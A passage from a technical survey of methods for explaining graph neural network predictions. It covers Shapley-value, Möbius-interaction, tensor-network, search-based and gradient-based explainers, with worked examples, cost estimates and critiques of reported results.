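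Each score uses 100 random samples. On Cora, with 1,433 features and 41 nodes in an average computation graph, the first step takes about 147,000 passes, and each later addition takes about 2,000. Features account for most of the computation. BA-Community has only ten features, and ZORRO took 7 to 15 seconds per node there, while SubgraphX took 4,895. ZORRO was also more precise, with 90 to 95 per cent of its selected nodes belonging to the correct house, compared with 72 per cent for SubgraphX and 87 to 89 per cent for two gradient methods.

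ZORRO doesn't require a connected explanation, so it can select two separate NO₂ groups. One version removes the selected nodes or features and searches again, which can reveal several independent reasons for the same prediction. But ZORRO can miss nodes that matter only together, because each ranks low alone and may never be among the ten candidates. It also selects the same features for every selected node, so it can't show that one word matters in one paper and a different word in another.

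Because ZORRO changes only features, it can't distinguish between two subgraphs with the same nodes but different edges. On BA-2motifs, random replacement would change nothing, just like replacement with averages, so even an empty explanation would get a perfect score.

*Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) selects nodes greedily and produces a connected subgraph. It chooses nodes that have a strong influence and differ from each other in their internal vectors, then adds a separate set of nodes to connect them. Readers can therefore distinguish the nodes that matter from those that only link them.

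### Growing from the target node

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, grow a connected explanation from the target node, one edge at a time. They measure how strongly a group of edges $A$ interacts by comparing the Shapley value of the group, treated as one player, with the values of its members:

$$B(A) = \phi([A]) - \sum_{e \in A} \phi(e)$$

In a pair, each edge's own value is what it adds when the other edge is absent. The edges c→a and a→t add 0.6 together and nothing separately, so their interaction is 0.6. The importance of a subgraph is the sum of $|B(A)|$ over all its groups of two or more edges, so a group that lowers the prediction counts as much as one that raises it.

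This score captures joint effects, but it can't distinguish between candidates for the first edge, because a single edge contains no group of two and so always has an importance of zero. In the three-edge example, a→t and b→t tie. If GISExplainer takes a→t, it can add c→a next and find the pair. If it takes b→t, it can't continue, because it extends the explanation only from the newest end node and $b$ has no other edges.

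Extending from the newest node also prevents the explanation from branching. If a prediction depends on five neighbours that have no links except to the target, GISExplainer can include only one of them. Elsewhere, however, the paper allows any edge that touches the current subgraph, which would permit branching. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck in local optima.

GISExplainer is also slow. Its computational complexity is at most $O(M \cdot 2^Q)$, where $M$ is the number of edges in the computation graph and $Q$ is the number in the candidate explanation. Considering only connected groups cut the running time by about 90 per cent, but explaining one node still took from 51 seconds on Tree-Cycles to 6,420 seconds on PubMed.

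Its fidelity on Cora was about twice SubgraphX's, 18.2 against 9.2 on a scale of 100. But its explanations contained 15 per cent of the edges, while SubgraphX's contained 9 per cent, and removing more edges tends to lower the prediction further. Each score is also an average over only 20 nodes.

### Ranking the edges once

EiG-Search, by Lu and colleagues, ranks the edges by deleting each one once. The score of an edge $e$ is

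$$s(e) = \frac{f(A) - f(A^{e})}{|A - A^{e}|}$$

where $A^{e}$ is the adjacency matrix without edge $e$. The paper calls this a linear gradient, but in an unweighted graph the denominator is the same for every edge, so only the drop in output affects the ranking. EiG-Search then tests one top-ranked set of each size and returns the one with the largest Fidelity+ minus Fidelity-.

For $m$ edges, the procedure takes about $3m$ passes, one for each deletion and two for each tested set. A molecule with 30 bonds needs fewer than 100 passes, compared with up to 2,400 for one expansion in SubgraphX. On Mutagenicity, EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per molecule, and SubgraphX took about 3,000 times as long. The number of passes grows linearly with the number of edges, but each pass also takes longer on a larger graph. The total time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of edges, although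 Lu and colleagues describe it as linear.

In the three-edge example, the deletion scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so the top two edges are the pair that greedy growth missed. EiG-Search instead has trouble when either of two substructures is enough for the prediction. In p-dinitrobenzene, if the network's prediction depends only on whether at least one NO₂ group is present, all four bonds of the two groups score zero, because deleting any one bond leaves the other group intact. Unlike SubgraphX, EiG-Search allows an explanation with separate pieces, but it may never test the right explanation.

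EiG-Search can find only sets made up of the top edges in its ranking. If the best explanation consists of the first, second and fifth edges, it has to include the third and fourth as well.

The second stage works with any edge ranking. Lu and colleagues added it to GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three gradient methods, and fidelity improved for all of them. Part of EiG-Search's advantage therefore comes from choosing the size separately for each graph, while other methods use a fixed size. The gain is partly circular, because the search selects the size that maximises the measure used in the test. That measure also doesn't penalise larger subgraphs. If the three-edge example had a fourth, irrelevant edge, the best pair would score 0.4 and the three original edges 0.8, so EiG-Search would return all three.

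### Narrowing the search to a small region

*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses single perturbations to find a promising region, then studies joint effects inside it. It weakens the message along one edge in one layer, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the output changes. After doing this for every edge in every layer, it keeps the 20 per cent of messages with the largest effects. The nodes and edges that carry these messages form the region.

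FSX then estimates a value for each node in the region by adding the nodes in 100 random orders. These values resemble Shapley values, but they give more weight to coalitions that contain many of the important messages, so they don't generally sum to the network's output.

In the paper's algorithm, the first stage runs the network once for every edge in every layer, although the abstract describes this stage as a single forward pass. For a BBBP molecule with 26 bonds and a three-layer network, that is 78 passes, or 156 if each bond counts as two directed edges. If the region has ten atoms, the second stage takes about 1,000 more passes. The total is about half of what SubgraphX may need for one expansion.

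Feng and colleagues report that FSX has higher Fidelity+ and shorter running times than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and two methods based on Shapley values, FlowX and GraphEXT. They don't compare it with SubgraphX. PGExplainer's reported running time presumably includes training, because a trained PGExplainer needs far fewer passes per explanation than FSX.

FSX can't recover anything that the first stage leaves out. It handles the path c→a→t well, since weakening either message lowers the output. But when either of two NO₂ groups is enough for the prediction, weakening one message may have no effect, so both groups can fall outside the region. The second stage could have detected that the groups are interchangeable if the region had included them.

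## Computing Shapley values from the structure of the graph

Sampling and search can both miss a joint effect because they test only some coalitions. But the layers of a GNN make many joint effects impossible, so an explainer can skip the coalitions that would only test for those. For some networks, it can then compute exact Shapley values in a reasonable time.

### Möbius interactions

The Möbius interaction of a group of players is the part of the output that the whole group produces together and that none of its subgroups accounts for. For a group $S$ it is

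$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T)$$

The interaction of a pair of players is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. Adding up the interactions of all the groups inside a coalition gives that coalition's output.

The three-edge example has eight groups of edges, counting the empty one, but only three have a non-zero interaction:

| Group | Interaction |
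|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| b→t | 0.2 |
| c→a, a→t | 0.6 |

The three numbers add up to 0.9, the score of the full graph. The coalition of a→t and b→t contains only the first two groups, so it scores 0.3.

A group's interaction takes effect when its last member joins. In a random order every member is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the members:

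$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

This gives 0.3 to c→a, 0.3 to a→t and 0.2 to b→t, as before. The 0.1 belongs to no edge.

A negative interaction is a sign of redundancy. Suppose a molecule's score rises by 0.6 if it has either or both of two NO₂ groups. If each group counts as one player, each has an interaction of 0.6 by itself, and the pair has an interaction of −0.6, which cancels the double counting. The pair's interaction is split equally between the two players, so each has a Shapley value of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

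A complete list of Möbius interactions can be far too long to read, so Muschalik and colleagues also compute Shapley interactions, which cover only groups of up to $k$ players and spread the effects of larger groups over the smaller ones. These are the Shapley values when $k = 1$ and the Möbius interactions when $k = n$.

For values of $k$ in between, there are several ways to spread the effects, and they can give very different numbers. Suppose the six atoms of a ring together add 1 to the score, but smaller groups of them add nothing. With $k = 2$, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 1/15 to each of the 15 pairs and zero to each atom. Another index, 2-SII, gives 0.2 to each pair and −1/3 to each atom. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, but someone reading only the second might conclude that every atom in the ring lowers the score.

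### Why most interactions in a GNN are zero

GraphSHAP-IQ, the method of Muschalik and colleagues, explains predictions about whole graphs, with nodes as the players. It masks only features, so the final vector of node $i$ depends only on which nodes in $N_i$ are unmasked, where $N_i$ is the set of nodes within $L$ steps of $i$, including $i$ itself.

If a group $S$ contains a node $j$ outside $N_i$, its interaction in node $i$'s vector is zero. The subsets of $S$ form pairs that differ only in whether they include $j$. The two subsets in a pair give node $i$ the same final vector but have opposite signs in the formula for $m(S)$, so their terms cancel.

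If the pooling step and the output layer are both linear, the network's output is a weighted sum of the entries of all the final vectors, plus a constant. A group's interaction in the output is then the same weighted sum of its interactions in those entries, so it is zero unless a single neighbourhood $N_i$ contains the whole group. Two nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can still interact, because the neighbourhood of a node between them can contain both.

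The output here has to be the class's raw score (its logit), because the softmax that turns raw scores into probabilities is not linear. The Shapley values therefore add up to a change in the raw score, not in the probability.

GraphSHAP-IQ uses this result as follows:

1. For every node, it lists all the subsets of its $L$-step neighbourhood and drops duplicates.
2. It runs the network once for each listed subset, with all other nodes masked.
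3. It computes the Möbius interaction of each listed subset. This takes no further passes, because the smaller subsets in the formula lie in the same neighbourhood and are already on the list.
4. It converts the interactions into Shapley values or Shapley interactions.

The number of passes equals the number of subsets on the list, $|\mathcal{I}|$, which satisfies

$$|\mathcal{I}| \le \sum_{i} 2^{|N_i|} \le n \cdot 2^{n_{\max}}$$

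where $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest neighbourhood. The cost is still exponential in the size of a neighbourhood, but at most linear in the size of the graph when the neighbourhoods stay the same size.

The shape of the graph decides how much this saves. The table gives the number of passes for two graphs with 20 nodes each.

| Layers | Path | Star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 272 | 1,048,576 |
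| 3 | 960 | 1,048,576 |

In a star, the centre's neighbourhood is the whole graph, so every coalition is on the list even with one layer.

The result also doesn't help with node classification, where the output depends on a single neighbourhood and GraphSHAP-IQ has to test every subset of it. A Cora paper has 41 nodes in its computation graph on average, and a graph of that size requires about two trillion passes.

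### How many passes GraphSHAP-IQ needs in practice

For one mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ took 7,693 passes, while testing every coalition would take $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Muschalik and colleagues also give typical speed-ups for several datasets, to the nearest power of ten. The first two datasets below contain drug-like molecules, and the last two contain proteins. Density is the number of edges as a percentage of the number in a complete graph.

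| Dataset | Average nodes | Density | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COX2 | 41 | 10.6 | $10^9$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |
| BZR | 36 | 13.0 | $10^8$ | $10^6$ | $10^4$ |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 18.3 | $10^5$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| ENZYMES | 33 | 32.0 | $10^6$ | $10^4$ | $10^3$ |
| PROTEINS | 39 | 42.4 | $10^5$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |

(The densities look about twice too high, perhaps because each edge counts once in each direction. A 41-atom molecule with a density of 10.6 per cent would have 87 bonds, or more than four per atom on average.)

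The speed-up is largest for the sparsest datasets, and each extra layer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 100. With one or two layers, many graphs of more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 passes. But even a hundredfold speed-up can leave the calculation infeasible, since a protein with 39 nodes would still need more than five billion passes.

Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, timed GraphSHAP-IQ on molecules from Mutagenicity:

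| Atoms | Largest neighbourhood | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 2,607 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 13 | 17,037 | 12.7 |
| 41 | 16 | 86,319 | 171 |
| 47 | 17 | 286,782 | 928 |

The 16-atom molecule took less time than the 12-atom one because its largest neighbourhood was smaller. Between the molecules with 36 and 47 atoms, the number of passes rose 17-fold and the time 73-fold, so the extra passes can't account for all of the increase. The rest may come from the algorithm's third step, where the published pseudocode adds up the outputs separately for each group. This takes $3^k$ additions for a neighbourhood of $k$ nodes, or 129 million for 17 nodes. The fast Möbius transform, a standard shortcut, would need about a million.

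When neighbourhoods are too large, GraphSHAP-IQ can evaluate only groups of nodes up to a chosen size. It then runs the network once on each larger neighbourhood and assigns whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained to the neighbourhood as a whole. With the same number of network runs, this was more accurate than sampling when most interactions involved small groups.

Interactions can show that atoms matter together, while Shapley values alone show only which atoms matter. In a benzene-containing molecule with 21 atoms, the largest positive interaction was among exactly the six atoms of the ring. In the 30-atom mutagenic molecule, the joint effects along the bonds of the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did by themselves.

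### Networks with a non-linear readout

The argument fails if the network applies a non-linear function after pooling. Suppose two atoms at opposite ends of a long molecule each add 1 to the pooled sum, and the output is $\max(0, \text{sum} - 1)$. Either atom alone gives an output of 0, while both together give 1. Their interaction is 1, however far apart they are. Taking a maximum over the nodes instead of a sum can also create interactions between distant nodes.

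GraphSHAP-IQ would never test this pair and would give both atoms a value of zero. A user can catch the mistake with one forward pass on the intact graph, because the interactions should add up to the model's output, which is 1, but here they add up to 0.

Muschalik and colleagues compared two-layer GCNs with linear and non-linear readouts on Mutagenicity. The networks were about equally accurate, both relied on NO₂, and their Shapley interactions for small groups were similar. But the non-linear readout produced substantially different Möbius interactions, including some between nodes that share no neighbourhood. Muschalik and colleagues don't report how large these distant interactions are across the dataset.

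They warn that other methods based on Shapley values also implicitly assume that distant interactions are negligible. With a non-linear readout, for example, SubgraphX can miss a joint effect no matter how many coalitions it samples, because it considers only nearby nodes.

### Tensor networks

TN-SHAP-G, by Heidari and Rabusseau, makes no assumption about the readout and needs only the network's outputs. It fits a surrogate to a sample of coalitions, as kernel SHAP does, but its surrogate can represent joint effects.

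A tensor is an array with any number of indices. A list of numbers has one index, and a table has two. The network's outputs for all coalitions of $n$ nodes form a tensor with $n$ indices, one for each node, where an index is 1 if its node is present and 0 if it is masked. This tensor has $2^n$ entries, which is too many to compute or store for a large graph.

A tensor network represents a large tensor by many small ones that share indices. In TN-SHAP-G, the network has the same shape as the input graph. Each node $u$ has a small tensor $A^{(u)}$, with one index for whether the node is present and one index for each of its edges. The tensors at the two ends of an edge share that edge's index, which can take $\chi$ different values. The number $\chi$ is called the bond dimension. The surrogate's output for a coalition $s$ is

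$$\hat{T}_s = \sum_{\alpha} \prod_{u} A^{(u)}_{s_u,\, \alpha_{N(u)}}$$

where $\alpha$ runs over all combinations of values for the edge indices, and $\alpha_{N(u)}$ stands for the values on $u$'s own edges. For two nodes joined by one edge, this is ordinary matrix multiplication.

On a path of 20 nodes with $\chi = 4$, each inner node has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 numbers and each end node has 8, so the surrogate has 592 numbers instead of about a million. But a node with $d$ neighbours needs $2\chi^d$ numbers. Even with $\chi = 4$, a highly cited paper with 20 neighbours would need about 2.2 trillion, which is impractical. Molecules suit the method much better because atoms have few bonds.

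### When a small tensor network is not enough

Suppose a single bond joins the two halves of a molecule, with ten atoms in each half. A table of the outputs has a row for every subset of the left half and a column for every subset of the right half. The rank of this table is the smallest number of terms of the form (function of the left half) × (function of the right half) that add up to it. The surrogate passes all information between the halves through one edge, so that edge's bond dimension $\chi$ must be at least the rank. If several edges join the halves, the product of their bond dimensions must be at least the rank.

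Some simple cases show how the rank can vary:

- If the output is the left half's contribution plus the right half's, the rank is at most 2.
- If the output is the square of that sum, every atom can interact with every other atom, but the rank is at most 3, because $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$.
- If the output is 1 only when the pattern of masked atoms on the left exactly mirrors the pattern on the right, the rank is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

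GraphSHAP-IQ therefore doesn't work with a non-linear readout, but TN-SHAP-G may still work. When the rank is too high for the chosen $\chi$, the surrogate has an error that more samples cannot remove.

Heidari and Rabusseau tried the method on a graph transformer similar to Graphormer, in which attention connects all the atoms. The surrogate explained only about half the variation in outputs for new coalitions ($R^2 = 0.524$), compared with over 90 per cent for message-passing networks.

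The shape of the tensor network also matters. Cutting a ring into two parts breaks two edges, so a ring-shaped surrogate can pass information between the parts through both. A chain of the same atoms has only one edge at each cut, so it generally needs a bond dimension of about $\chi^2$ to match a ring with bond dimension $\chi$. In the experiments, graph-shaped surrogates recovered Shapley values and pairwise interactions better than chains with the same number of parameters.

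### Exact Shapley values from the surrogate

Imagine that every node joins at a random time between 0 and 1. If node $u$ joins at time $t$, each other node is already present with probability $t$. Let $g_u(t)$ be the average amount that $u$ then adds to the output. Averaging over all joining times gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_u = \int_0^1 g_u(t)\, dt$$

In the three-edge example, the edge c→a adds 0.6 if a→t is present and nothing otherwise, so $g(t) = 0.6t$ and the integral is 0.3. If a ring of six bonds adds 1 only when complete, each bond has $g(t) = t^5$ and the integral is 1/6.

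The function $g_u$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n - 1$, so its values at $n$ different values of $t$ determine it. A tensor network can compute each value without enumerating the coalitions. Each node's tensor receives the weights $1-t$ for "masked" and $t$ for "present", except $u$'s, which receives −1 and 1 so that the result is the difference $u$ makes. These calculations are fast on graphs that are almost trees, as most molecules are.

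The resulting values are exact for the surrogate but approximate for the GNN. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if the surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every coalition, no Shapley value is off by more than $2\varepsilon$. In practice they can check only a sample of coalitions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. However, they found that surrogates with a higher $R^2$ on new coalitions usually gave more accurate Shapley values.

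### How accurate TN-SHAP-G is

Heidari and Rabusseau compared the results with exact Shapley values on molecules of up to 20 atoms. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if one list of values is a positive multiple of the other, so it doesn't detect values that are all too large by the same factor. On two sets of molecules, the average similarity was 0.998 and 0.993 for Shapley values, and 0.96 and 0.97 for pairwise interactions.

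The paper states that TN-SHAP-G exceeds 0.99 with as few as 50 forward passes, but its table of sample sizes supports only the claim that 50 passes are enough to exceed 0.95. That is still fewer than the 500 passes that averaging over random orders took to reach 0.95, or the 5,000 that the sampling method SHAP-IQ took. Of the tests that exceeded 0.99, one used 115 passes for synthetic graphs of 11 nodes and another used about 480 for molecules of up to 14 atoms.

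The theory doesn't explain why so few samples are enough. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that the number of coalitions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. But with $\chi = 8$, which they used for several tests, a single carbon atom with four neighbours has 8,192 parameters, many times the number of samples. The real outputs must be much simpler than the theorem's worst case.

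Other tests changed the task:

| Test | Shapley values | Pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Masking features, up to 14 atoms | 0.9999 | 0.991 |
| Deleting atoms, same molecules | 0.989 | 0.886 |
| Graph transformer, six molecules | 0.915 | not given |

Deleting atoms changes the paths that messages can take, which makes the outputs harder to imitate. The effects of three atoms depend heavily on which coalitions are sampled. Adding coalitions that differ only in the atoms of a triangle raised the similarity for these effects from 0.48 to 0.91.

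GraphSHAP-IQ was faster for a single explanation. On 20 molecules with at most 20 atoms, TN-SHAP-G took 198 seconds and GraphSHAP-IQ took 12. With a smaller training budget on a GPU, the times were about 4.2 and 2.1 seconds. Heidari and Rabusseau emphasise that TN-SHAP-G becomes faster when the user queries the same graph repeatedly, since it trains only once. But GraphSHAP-IQ doesn't have to repeat its passes either, because the user can store its Möbius interactions, which give every Shapley value and interaction for that graph.

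The case for TN-SHAP-G is stronger on graphs that GraphSHAP-IQ can't handle. GraphSHAP-IQ could process fewer than 30 per cent of the graphs in PROTEINS, which have up to 620 nodes. For the large graphs, TN-SHAP-G groups the nodes into 12 to 18 regions and fits a tensor network to them. It used 20 to 40 samples per node, or about 25,000 for the largest graph. On ten graphs with 100 or more nodes, $R^2$ stayed above 0.8.

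Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for comparison on graphs this large, so Heidari and Rabusseau report that their estimates add up to the right total, with an error of at most about $10^{-5}$. This mostly confirms that the surrogate fits the full and empty coalitions, which are always among the samples. It doesn't show that the surrogate divides the total correctly among the nodes.

### Letting only connected coalitions cooperate

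GraphSHAP-IQ and TN-SHAP-G use the graph to compute ordinary Shapley values, while other methods use it to change how the values are defined. In *GStarX*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that the Shapley value gives a coalition the same weight whether or not its nodes are connected.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a film review that contains the phrases "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour". In the graph of this sentence, "not" is linked to "good" only through "bad". The Shapley value of "good" still includes the effect of the coalition "not good", which makes the word look less positive. Zhang and colleagues would let "not" and "good" interact only when "bad" is also present.

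Roger Myerson proposed a value of this kind in 1977. It splits each coalition into its connected pieces, adds up the outputs of the pieces, and computes Shapley values from these sums:

$$f^{G}(S) = \sum_{C} f(C)$$

where $C$ runs over the connected pieces of $S$, and the output for the empty coalition is set to zero. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) extends this to groups of nodes with the Myerson–Taylor index. For single nodes the index equals the Myerson value, and on a complete graph, where every coalition is connected, it equals the Shapley–Taylor index.

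GStarX uses a different value, by Hamiache and Navarro, which also takes account of how closely the nodes are connected. When a connected group $S$ joins with a neighbour $j$, the surplus is

$$f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S) - f(\{j\})$$

For every neighbour, the method adds a fixed share of this surplus to the group's value. It gives each disconnected group the sum of its pieces' values. It repeats these steps until the values settle. Each node's score is the final value of the group that contains only that node. Zhang and colleagues compare this to message passing, since both spread information from neighbour to neighbour.

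The differences are easiest to see with three nodes in a row. Suppose the output is 1 if both end nodes keep their features and 0 otherwise, so the middle node's features don't affect it.

| Value | End node | Middle node | End node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Myerson | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hamiache–Navarro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The Hamiache–Navarro value ranks the middle node first, although masking its features never changes the output. The middle node carries messages between the other two, which might justify the ranking, but an explainer that deletes nodes instead of masking their features already measures that role. If the explainer deletes nodes and the model uses sum pooling and a linear output layer, a disconnected coalition's raw score is the sum of its connected components' scores, apart from a constant, so the Myerson and Shapley values are identical.

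With a non-linear readout, disconnected nodes can interact, but Myerson's value and GStarX's ignore the coalitions that would reveal this interaction. If a network wrongly combined "not" with "good" across the sentence, the Shapley value could help expose that error, which a structure-aware value would tend to hide. Zhang and colleagues report better fidelity than earlier methods on molecules and sentences, so the restriction can still help find useful subgraphs.

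The calculation still takes a lot of compute. The exact version of GStarX runs the network on all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ nodes and repeatedly multiplies a matrix that has one row and one column per coalition. That matrix has about a million entries for ten nodes and about a trillion for 20, so GStarX samples coalitions on larger graphs.

### A quantum algorithm

*QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) proposes estimating Shapley values on a quantum computer. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ordinary random sampling needs a number of evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, while a quantum technique called amplitude estimation needs only about $1/\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly 100 evaluations instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

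QGShap doesn't achieve this saving in its current form, because it first runs the GNN on every subset of nodes on an ordinary computer. The exact Shapley values can be computed from those outputs with simple arithmetic. The method also needs a qubit for every node, and noise in real quantum hardware would reduce its accuracy. Jena and colleagues tested it only on a simulator, with graphs of at most eight nodes, and the two sets of experiments took about 31 and 42 hours.

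## Explaining without perturbation: gradients, relevance propagation and self-explaining networks

A network's gradients and internal vectors contain information about every edge and feature, so an explainer with access to them may need only one run on the intact graph and no perturbation. Alternatively, a developer can build a network that outputs an explanation along with each prediction.

### Saliency and integrated gradients

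Saliency scores an edge by the gradient of the output with respect to the edge's weight, which is how fast the output changes as the weight moves away from 1. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for all edges and features together.

In the three-edge example, the score of a weighted graph was $0.1 + 0.6\,m_{ca}m_{at} + 0.2\,m_{bt}$. At the full graph, the gradients are 0.6 for c→a, 0.6 for a→t and 0.2 for b→t. Each gradient equals the drop in score from deleting that edge alone, because the score is linear in each weight when the others are fixed. Saliency therefore counts the joint effect of c→a and a→t twice, just as single deletions do.

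Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. With the empty graph as the baseline, the score of edge $e$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_e}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha)\, d\alpha$$

where every edge has the same weight $\alpha$. In practice, the explainer averages the gradients at a few dozen points on the line.

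| Weight of every edge | c→a | a→t | b→t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full graph) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 (empty graph) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average along the line | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The averages equal the Shapley values in this example, but the two methods can give different results. The Shapley value uses graphs in which each edge is either present or absent, whereas integrated gradients uses graphs in which every edge is partly present. The results agree when the output is linear in each edge weight separately, which is rarely true of a real network.

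Suppose a network with a ReLU activation outputs $\max(0,\, 2m_1 + m_2 - 1)$. The output is 1 with only the first edge, 0 with only the second and 2 with both, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Along the line $m_1 = m_2 = \alpha$, the output stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches 1/3, and the gradients are then 2 and 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1.33 and 0.67, dividing the same total of 2 differently. The two methods can also differ when an edge carries information in more than one layer, because its weight enters the output as a square or a higher power.

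For features, saliency gives one gradient per feature of each node. Kakkad and colleagues describe several variants. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradients, so its scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, to keep only what supports the prediction. Grad-CAM scores nodes rather than features, by multiplying each node's final vector by the average gradient with respect to those vectors. A node's final vector already contains information from its neighbours, so a high score may be due to a neighbour's features.

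The plain gradient can also give a high score to a word that a paper in Cora doesn't contain, since adding the word might change the prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value avoids this, but then an absent word always scores zero, even if its absence affects the prediction.

### Objections to gradients, and how saliency performs

An edge in an unweighted graph is either present or absent, so the tiny change a gradient describes never occurs in the data. Kakkad and colleagues object more generally that sensitivity differs from importance. They and Akkas also point to saturation, where the output hardly responds to the input.

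Redundancy is one cause of saturation. If either of two NO₂ groups adds 0.6 to a score and having both adds no more, a natural formula for the weighted graph is $0.6\,(m_1 + m_2 - m_1 m_2)$, with one weight per group. In the full graph, where both weights are 1, both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients gives each group 0.3, because raising one group's weight still increases the score while the other's is below 1.

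Converting raw scores into probabilities is another cause. With two classes, the gradient of a probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. This factor is the same for every edge, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it makes edge scores from different predictions hard to compare. Taking the gradient of the raw score instead avoids this problem.

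Despite these objections, saliency was a consistently strong baseline in earlier comparisons and often beat more elaborate methods, as He and Mishne (2025) note in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*. Saliency was also the fastest method in the GNNShap tests, though less faithful than GNNShap.

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares explainers on BA-Shapes and on Infection, a synthetic dataset in which the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. The table gives the AUC for three-layer versions of GAT and GATv2, two attention-based networks.

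| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.818 |

Saliency beat GNNExplainer in three of the four cases. Integrated gradients did better than saliency on Infection but was close to guessing on BA-Shapes with GATv2. Averaging the gradients therefore doesn't reliably improve on saliency.

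### Learned masks follow the sign of the gradient

He and Mishne offer a reason why GNNExplainer can do worse than the gradients it uses. Their argument concerns a single edge in a two-class network, with all other weights fixed. If the gradient is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, raising the weight always makes the predicted class more likely, so the best weight is 1; if the gradient is always negative, the best weight is 0. Apart from the effect of its penalties, GNNExplainer's weights therefore depend on the sign of the gradient but not its magnitude. In the three-edge example, all gradients are positive, so without a size penalty GNNExplainer would give b→t the same weight as the other two edges.

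They tested this with a one-layer linear network on graphs of 2,000 nodes, ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. The network had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. For a "red" prediction, GNNExplainer gave the edges from blue neighbours a weight of zero, the same as the irrelevant edges from grey ones. Its masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to masks that simply assign 1 to each edge with a clearly positive gradient and 0 to the rest. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovered the evidence from blue neighbours.

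With a four-layer network on Infection, the similarity was 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lists of non-negative numbers are similar even by chance. For example, a long list of 1s has a similarity of about 0.87 to a list of random numbers between 0 and 1.

The theory also requires that gradients keep their sign. He and Mishne varied the edge weights in networks with one to five layers and found that few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. They acknowledge that studying one edge at a time may miss dependencies between edges. In the earlier example with a size penalty of 0.25, whether c→a's weight rose or fell depended on the weight of a→t.

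In a network without non-linear activations, gradients also give the exact effect of deleting a message. If every edge has a separate weight in each layer, the output is linear in each of these weights, so the gradient for a weight equals the drop in output from deleting the corresponding message. He and Mishne prove this, and also that deleting several messages from the same layer lowers the output by the sum of their gradients. One backward pass can therefore replace a separate forward pass for each message. With ReLU activations the equality is only approximate, because a deletion can switch neurons on or off.

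### Why explanations of many nodes are hard to batch

A GNN can classify every node of a graph in one forward pass, but a single backward pass can't explain all those predictions. Suppose node 1 is a neighbour of nodes 2 and 3. Backpropagating from the predictions for nodes 2 and 3 at once gives the sum of their gradients at node 1, which doesn't show how much node 1 mattered to each prediction. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, call this gradient mixing. The usual solution is to explain the nodes one after another, which takes $n$ backward passes for $n$ nodes. GNNExplainer has the same problem because it also relies on gradients.

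Their method avoids mixing by splitting the graph into separate pieces:

1. An algorithm called METIS divides the nodes into $c$ clusters of similar size, cutting as few edges as possible.
2. Each cluster receives copies of the nodes and edges it lost at its border, going out as many steps as the GNN has layers. Every original node then has its whole computation graph inside its cluster.
3. The explainer takes one original node from each cluster and explains them together. The clusters have no edges between them, so their gradients can't mix.

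The number of rounds falls from the number of nodes to the size of the largest cluster. For the 2,708 papers in Cora and 128 clusters, that is about 21 rounds. But the copies make each round larger. If they add $r$ edges to the original $m$, the method reduces the total computation only if

$$c > 1 + \frac{r}{m}$$

The table gives the results for GNNExplainer on Cora with a GAT.

| Clusters | Seconds for all nodes | Edges, relative to the original |
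|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,069 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 574 | 5.3 |
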